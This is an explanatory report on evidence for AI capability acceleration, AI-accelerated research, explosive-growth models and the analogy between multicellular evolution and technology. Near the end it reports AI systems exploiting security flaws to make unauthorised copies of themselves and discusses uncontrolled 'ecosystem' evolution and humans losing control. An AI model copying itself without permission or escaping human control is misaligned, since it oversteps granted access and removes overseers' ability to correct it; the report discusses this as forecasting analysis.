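The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers fitted eight curves to this index, METR's time horizons, and their own mathematics and coding indexes. They repeatedly fitted each curve to earlier data and checked how well it predicted the next six months.

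Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines fitted these best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. The researchers took logarithms of the time horizons, so each straight line for that measure represents exponential growth. This pattern resembles Hanson's growth modes more than a hyperbola, although several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well.

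The exception was the coding index, based on a benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed steady progress, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and use them for training, so the acceleration may be weaker in other fields.

Revenue has a more natural unit than a benchmark score. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total would have grown faster as Anthropic's share increased, even if neither company's own growth rate rose.

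Suppose one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 10 and grows tenfold. Their total revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up a larger share of it each year. This kind of acceleration would end if the shares stopped changing.

### Do the tests reflect real work?

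Models do much worse when success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks.

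Even in programming, AI work that passes an automatic test may not be useful. A study summarised in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

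*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside the companies. Naam's comparison implies that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He contrasts these times with 26.7 hours, an estimate he converted from Epoch's index to METR's scale.

That estimate looks too high, because METR's later tests found a similar horizon at 50% success, and the horizon at 80% must be shorter. But even the 6.75 hours from the example above is more than 30 times OpenAI's figure. Staff requests are messier than test tasks, and some may be impossible.

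A constant gap would be consistent with exponential growth, because it wouldn't change the doubling time. Naam's more damaging claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. Four months is a short time, but if the gap keeps growing, METR's doubling time will be a poor guide to progress on everyday work.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

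METR studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October 2026, using internal data and about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI assistance causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration.

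The estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. It also depends on the assumption that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as one lower down. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check the most important part of the case, including why METR credits AI.

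The timing of the acceleration is also open to interpretation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump, with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. In a share-offering filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, but based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

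Doubling the overall rate of progress would require much more than doubling research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats capability as the product of computing power and software efficiency, so their growth rates add. If each contributes half of the growth and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, software efficiency must grow three times as fast to double the total growth rate.

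Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that progress rises with the square root of each. Tripling progress with no extra computing power would then take nine times as much labour, and more as easy ideas run out. She suggests roughly ten times as much labour, which is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey partly because people find it hard to judge such effects accurately. Counting code can also overstate productivity. Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, and *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026) infers from this that each researcher gets more than twice as much done. But if half of a researcher's work isn't coding and AI can't speed up that half,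 even instant coding could only double useful output, and most of the extra code would have little value.

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen steadily. Google attributed an above-trend score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

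Yet Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, said in late November that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if ideas are getting harder to find, because a company would then need ever more research effort just to keep its pace, and AI could be supplying the increase. The measured trend is still better evidence about speed than an interview remark.

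### Could AI research keep accelerating by itself?

Suppose better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. The number of researchers, $L$, then rises in proportion to the level of technology, $A$, and the research equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cL^aA^b \propto A^{a+b}.$$

Growth is faster than exponential if $a + b$ is above 1, or equivalently, if each past doubling of research effort produced more than one doubling of technology. Chips easily meet this condition, because transistor numbers grew about five times as fast as research effort. In the economy as a whole, technology grew only about a third as fast as research effort, so the condition isn't met.

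The ratio for AI software is uncertain, and past progress also relied on a growing supply of chips for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and only labour increases, the ratio halves. An acceleration that begins when AI starts to help could therefore fade as ideas get harder to find. Cotra thinks it could instead compound very quickly, and that simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. That extrapolation holds only if the loop stays strong enough throughout, and one year of partly redacted data isn't enough to establish that.

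### From AI research to the whole economy

A broader argument is that AI could cause explosive economic growth, which Davidson defined in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* as more than 30% a year, or a doubling every 2.6 years. Today, a country can use its output to build more machines but not more workers, so it eventually has too few people to run the machines. AI and robots that could do every job would remove this limit.

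Let $K$ be the stock of machines, including AI workers, and let $A$ now be the output that each unit of machinery produces in a year. If the economy reinvests a share $s$ of its output, then, ignoring wear,

$$Y = AK, \qquad \frac{dK}{dt} = sAK.$$

With $A$ fixed, the economy grows exponentially at rate $sA$, even without new inventions. Suppose equipment costing $50,000 does the work of a person who produces $50,000 a year. An economy that reinvests a fifth of its output would grow by 20% a year. If the equipment cost $25,000, the economy would grow by 40% a year.

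Growth becomes hyperbolic if the same AI workers also do research. The growth rate of $K$ is $sA$, so each improvement in technology makes the machine workforce, including its researchers, grow faster. Take the pessimistic estimate for the whole economy, with $a$ at 1 and $b$ at −2, and suppose research effort rises in proportion to output. Technology then approaches the path

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{s}{3}A^2,$$

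which is a hyperbola. Ideas still get harder to find, but the number of researchers grows fast enough to more than compensate. This is the feedback in Kremer's population model, with factories and computers in place of births. Richer societies chose to have fewer children, but companies would have a reason to build more AI workers as long as they were profitable.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) added that the transition could itself produce a burst of growth, as companies automated many tasks within a few years. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that objections such as regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation were too serious for them to be highly confident.

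### What could prevent explosive growth?

**Tasks that AI can't do.** The simple model assumes that AI can do everything. Suppose instead that production needs every task in fixed proportions, AI does a share $f$ of the work at almost no cost, and people move to the rest. Output can then rise by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

Automating half of the work doubles output, and automating 90% raises it tenfold. A tenfold rise over 20 years is growth of about 12% a year, which is extraordinary but not explosive by Davidson's definition. Growth of 30% a year for 20 years would multiply output 190-fold, so AI would have to do more than 99% of the work.

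Jones and Tonetti built a newer model around such weak links and fitted it to the history of American automation. In it, growth accelerates very slowly. Output is only 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. There is good reason to doubt these dates, because past machines each took over a narrow set of tasks, while AI could learn many at once. But the limit on output remains until machines can do nearly all the essential work.

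A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, no matter how quickly AI chose the drug. AI could run more trials at once, and its better predictions could reduce the number needed. These improvements would help most in software and least in fields such as medicine, so growth might become very uneven.

**Energy and chips.** The computing power that a dollar buys has been doubling roughly every two years, so an AI workforce that grows faster than that needs either more spending or more efficient software. It also needs power stations and chip factories, which take years to build. Energy use could eventually grow a great deal, because people use far less than a thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight, but this doesn't show that it could grow quickly.

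Construction delays rule out a singularity but not necessarily explosive growth. The growth rate may depend less on how intelligent the AI is than on how long a complete set of mines, factories, power plants and robots takes to build a copy of itself. If that took two years, output could double every two years, or grow by about 41% a year. If it took five years, growth would be about 15% a year.

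**Slow adoption.** Electricity took decades to raise productivity, and laws, unions or cautious managers could delay AI too. But competition puts pressure on companies and countries that wait. The feedback could also begin in a few industries that make chips, robots and power equipment, before hospitals or schools adopt AI. Those industries still need land, permits and customers, so their growth depends partly on the rest of the economy.

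### Which observations would help decide?

For AI itself, the most useful evidence would be a doubling time measured on one unchanged set of tasks. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to about 350 by the end of 2027, compared with about 100 if it doubled every seven months. A figure well above 350 would suggest faster-than-exponential growth, but timing people on such long tasks would be slow and expensive. Horizons on ordinary work inside companies would be even more informative, especially if other companies released the kind of data that OpenAI and Google have released.

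The case that AI is speeding up research would be stronger if progress stayed fast when a company's computing power stopped growing, or if other companies found that their pace had doubled, as Anthropic did. It would be weaker if Anthropic's progress fell back to its earlier rate after one jump. Useful new evaluations designed by AI would be a good sign that models were overcoming their weakness in judgement.

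Explosive growth would have to show up in physical production. Early signs would include robots that do most of the work of building more robots, shorter construction times for factories and power plants, and world output growing well above its usual 3 to 4% a year for several years in a row. If AI did most research by the early 2030s and output still grew at about its present rate, that would be strong evidence that bottlenecks limit growth.

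## Is multicellular life a good model for technological change?

An argument from analogy works only if the features that two cases share help to cause the predicted outcome. Researchers test drugs on mice because mice break down many chemicals in much the same way as people do. Mice and people also both have hair, but that isn't evidence about how a heart drug will work in people. Cells joined together into bodies, much as inventions joined together into industries. This resemblance, like any other between cells and technology, is evidence about technological progress only if the shared feature affected the pace of evolution.

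Multicellular life supports a forecast of steady technological acceleration only if evolution steadily accelerated after cells joined together. Most measures of the fossil record don't clearly show that it did.

### Five features compared

| Feature | Multicellular life | Technology | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units that combine | Related cells stay together after dividing | Engineers join parts from any source | Loose |
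| Division of labour | Most cells give up reproduction for good | People, companies and machines specialise, but can often change roles | Partial |
| New routes for information | Chemical signals and finer control of genes | Writing, printing and computer networks | Close |
| Feedback on further change | New organisms create ways of life for others | New tools help people make better tools | Close |
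| Outside limits | Oxygen and food | Energy, materials and time for experiments | Close |

Multicellular life and technology differ most in the units they are built from. Natural selection had to limit conflict between cells before large bodies could evolve. Machine parts don't compete to reproduce, so this problem can't delay a new machine. People and companies do have similar conflicts, which they manage with contracts, wages and laws.

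Specialisation makes a body or a factory more productive, but it speeds up further progress only if some of the specialists look for improvements. Researchers do this in societies, but no cell in an animal's body works on improving the design of the animal's descendants.

The comparison works better for changes in how information is passed on. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* explains how a change in the way organisms inherit information can alter what their descendants can evolve. Once genes shared a chromosome, cells copied them together, which reduced conflict between them. The original advantage may have been simply efficiency or stability, but organisms with chromosomes could later evolve networks of genes that separate replicating molecules could not have formed. Writing has a similar history. Its earliest known users, in Mesopotamia, mostly kept accounts, and modern science came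 thousands of years later.

Life has removed some of its own external limits. For example, microbes released oxygen into the atmosphere, and larger organisms later depended on it. But this change was unintended and took more than a billion years, whereas people can decide to build a power station when electricity runs short.

### The case for the comparison

Cells and engineers both store and reuse solutions. The genes that lay out a fly's body from head to tail are closely related to the genes that do the same job in a mouse. Programmers use libraries of existing code, and a washing-machine designer orders a standard motor instead of inventing one. Because the parts already work, a change in how they fit together can quickly produce something new.

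Multicellular life and technology both greatly increase what existing parts can do by combining them at a new level of organisation. Cells with the same genome can form a liver or a brain, depending on which genes they use and how they are arranged. A computer can do accounts or play chess with the same chip. These new abilities could plausibly affect the pace of later change.

*Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018) tests one set of conditions on seven biological transitions, seven cultural ones and the origin of language, which links the two. A common set of causes would make the analogy much stronger. However, all 15 test cases are transitions that happened. To show that the conditions are enough to produce a transition, researchers would also need to look for cases where the conditions held and no transition followed. Shared causes also wouldn't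 show that transitions happen at an increasing rate.

### Where the cases differ

Technology spreads between lineages far more easily than genes do among animals. Car makers could adopt anti-lock brakes from aircraft, but bats have no way to acquire feathers from birds. Suppose there are 1,000 lineages, each producing one useful innovation every million years on average, and a complex organism needs any ten of them. If the lineages can't share, a typical one takes 10 million years and the fastest takes about three million. If they can all copy each other, they all have ten after about 10,000 years. This exaggerates the advantage of copying, because many innovations don't work together.

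Some organisms do copy genes across lineages. Bacteria can acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from very different bacteria, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) points out. But animals, which unlike bacteria evolved large bodies with many tissues, share genes much less. Copying across lineages, one of the main reasons to expect fast technological progress, was therefore weak in the organisms used as a model for that progress.

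A company can plan ahead, losing money on a product for ten years because it expects a later version to sell, whereas natural selection can't favour a currently harmful trait for its future usefulness. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich treat this as a difference of degree. They argue that an evolutionary process becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents take more control of it.

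When chips became harder to improve, companies kept the number of transistors doubling by employing many more researchers. In evolution, the nearest equivalent to research effort is the number of mutations that natural selection can test, which depends on population size and generation time and doesn't increase when a problem gets harder. Large animals have smaller populations and longer generations than microbes, so this testing probably slowed in the lineages whose bodies grew.

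Multicellularity evolved many times, but a burst of new life forms almost never followed soon after. Technology has false starts too. In the first century, Hero of Alexandria described a ball that spun under steam power, but useful steam engines came some 1,600 years later.

Single-celled life still flourishes. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* stresses that after a transition, complex organisms live alongside simple ones and do not replace them. Some old technologies also survive, as bicycles survived the car, but buyers often abandon them almost completely, as they did vacuum-tube computers. When animals appeared, the most complex organism changed enormously, but the typical organism remained a microbe. Economic output depends on ordinary work as well as the most advanced, so a history of the most complex organisms is a poor model for it.

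### The lineage that led to us

The path from cells to apes and computers looks like a general trend partly because we trace it backwards from ourselves, which leaves out lineages that barely changed, such as the bead-like *Horodyskia*. Suppose 1,024 lineages each have an even chance of becoming more complex in each of ten periods. On average, one will become more complex in all ten. Its descendants, looking back at their own ancestry, would find ten advances in a row and might infer a law of progress, although the typical lineage advanced only five times.

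The evidence about intelligence is also biased, because nobody would be here to notice if it had never evolved. We therefore can't infer much about how likely it was from the fact that it evolved at least once. Traits that evolved several times are better evidence. Crows and octopuses can solve problems, although their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago, which suggests that complex learning, at least, wasn't a lucky accident in a single lineage. But this isn't evidence that technology was likely, since neither crows nor octopuses have developed industry.

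### What counts as a major transition?

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry tried to identify evolution's largest changes without relying on a simple ladder that leads to humans. *Early evolution without a tree of life* gives the eight entries on their 1995 list: replicating molecules in compartments, chromosomes, DNA and proteins, eukaryotic cells, sex, multicellular life, colonies and human societies. Szathmáry later revised the list to seven entries, still ending with human societies and language.

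The original theory's two criteria were the loss of independent reproduction and new ways to store and transmit information. Critics objected that the resulting list mixed different kinds of event. Language changed how people pass on information, for example, but Mills and colleagues note that it didn't turn free-living people into parts of a higher-level individual.

Many biologists now use only the reproduction criterion. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* gives four uncontroversial examples: the first primitive cells, eukaryotic cells, multicellular organisms, and colonies like those of social insects, in which most members don't breed. Technology easily meets the information criterion, since writing and computers changed how people store and share knowledge, but it fails the reproduction criterion because people can have children without it.

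Neither criterion implies acceleration. According to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought the transitions could easily not have happened and that there might be no more. The paper also describes an alternative view, in which open-ended evolution is bound to produce major transitions even though each particular one is an accident, but that view provides no timetable for them.

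The lists don't show a clear speed-up either, and the shape of the curve again depends largely on which list is chosen. Half of the eight transitions belong to early evolution. The biologist Eugene Koonin's list begins with protein folds and viruses and ends with the main groups of animals, so it contains no major transition from roughly the last half a billion years.

### Could AI be the next transition?

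In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Paul Rainey applies the stricter criterion to AI. He argues that tools, language and culture have influenced human evolution without usually creating new individuals. Today's language models are similar. Developers retrain them and keep the improvements, but the models don't have offspring. Rainey calls this "persistence without descent".

Rainey describes two ways people and AI could form a new individual. AI systems might begin to reproduce and evolve independently, then form lasting partnerships with people, much as two microbes once merged into the eukaryotic cell. Alternatively, parents might pass AI systems on to their children. If each child received a version of the parents' system, including what it had learned, natural selection could act on the person and the AI together. This would be slow by technological standards, because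 with a generation every 25 to 30 years, a century would allow only three or four rounds of selection.

Companies might change sooner. They compete, but don't usually produce new companies that closely resemble them. If a company stored its routines, training and decision-making in an AI system, it could copy that system to a new site and recruit people to work with it. Markets could then favour the combinations of people and AI that copied themselves most reliably.

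Humans wouldn't necessarily be in charge. One of the microbes that formed the eukaryotic cell gave rise to the nucleus, which controls much of the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, even though they created AI. These possibilities are speculative, and greater dependence on AI wouldn't be enough to show that a transition had begun. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (2026) likewise argues that cooperation and dependence don't show whether a new centre of control has emerged.

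Szathmáry has also considered whether AI could bring about the next transition. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two scenarios. In the "breeder" scenario, people decide which AI systems to copy. In the "ecosystem" scenario, the systems spread and compete without that control. They write that evolvable AI "could mark a shift in the units and substrates of evolution".

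The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that researchers see early signs of a transition: AI systems are becoming more complex, developers can pass on learned changes as separate modules, and teams of AI agents are starting to function as larger units. But two thresholds remain, because people still maintain the systems and deployment rules still limit open-ended evolution. Open Forum adds that similar trends occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so the trends in AI aren't yet evidence of a major transition.

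In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that current AI development is much closer to breeding. One disputed example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code. People chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents produce successors. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues point out that AI systems have already exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies of themselves. They accept that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but say it could allow the ecosystem scenario to begin. Boudry therefore describes today's AI better, but this is limited reassurance if copying becomes easier.

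The two scenarios also imply different speeds. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, AI with human breeders can improve by design and inherit what earlier systems learned. This is a good reason to expect AI to change faster than life did, and a reason not to use life's pace to predict AI's.

Fast evolution in an ecosystem might not produce much useful technology. Tom Ray, who compared multicellularity with parallel computing, also built Tierra, a digital world in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites soon evolved that exploited other programs to avoid some of the work of copying. Hosts evolved resistance, and other parasites then exploited the first parasites. Selection favoured programs that got copied, whether or not they were useful to people.

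### What does human evolution suggest about the speed of AI?

Some AI forecasters draw on the evolution of human intelligence instead of multicellularity. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that humans and chimpanzees separated recently in evolutionary terms and have very similar DNA, yet humans are far more capable. He takes this as evidence that intelligence may have a threshold beyond which a small improvement has enormous effects. If so, AI could also improve very suddenly.

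Paul Christiano replies that evolution didn't consistently select for intelligence. If selection for it became strong only recently, human abilities could have risen smoothly from then on and still look like a sudden jump on a timescale of millions of years. He expects no similar change in AI, because developers always select for usefulness. Others argue that the human jump came from culture. Once people could learn from one another well enough to accumulate knowledge, a modest change in their brains could have had a large effect.

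But AI developers sometimes change what they reward. The faster growth in METR's time horizons since 2024 may partly reflect such a change, though a shift to a faster exponential is much milder than the sudden leap a threshold might produce.

Comparisons with evolution are even less useful for estimating quantities. In an early forecast of AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra estimated that repeating evolution from the earliest animals to humans would take about $10^{41}$ operations, and that training one human brain over a lifetime would take about $10^{24}$. That is a difference of a factor of $10^{17}$, or about 56 doublings. Even if the computing power available for training doubled every six months, going from the lower estimate to the higher one would take 28 years. Cotra gave the evolutionary estimate only 10% of the weight in her forecast.

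### What would the comparison predict?

If technology followed the same pattern as animal life, a new kind of organisation would appear and have little effect for a long time. Then an outside limit, like low oxygen for animals, would ease, new forms would spread rapidly, and growth would later slow. *The Biological Big Bang model for the major transitions in evolution* similarly proposes that bursts of new forms mark the boundary between two phases of evolution.

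Neural networks fit the first part of this pattern fairly well. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced an early version, the perceptron, in 1958, but networks came to dominate AI only in the 2010s, when researchers had fast graphics chips and large datasets. A lack of computing power had held the idea back, much as a lack of oxygen may have held back early multicellular life.

We can't infer from the pattern how long each stage should last. The second jump in maximum body size came about a billion years after *Qingshania* and took about 150 million years, so the delay was roughly seven times as long as the burst. If the same ratio applied to neural networks, a delay from 1958 to 2012 would be followed by a burst of about eight years, ending around 2020, but AI progress sped up after that. We had no good reason to expect the same ratio, but without a rule like that, we can't use the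 analogy to predict when a burst will end.

Growth could be nearly exponential during the burst, as in the early part of an S-curve, but the doubling time changes over the whole sequence. For maximum body size, it fell sharply during the second jump and then lengthened. A technology with the same history would speed up and later slow down, and forecasters in the middle of the burst would have to examine the technology itself to find the next limit.
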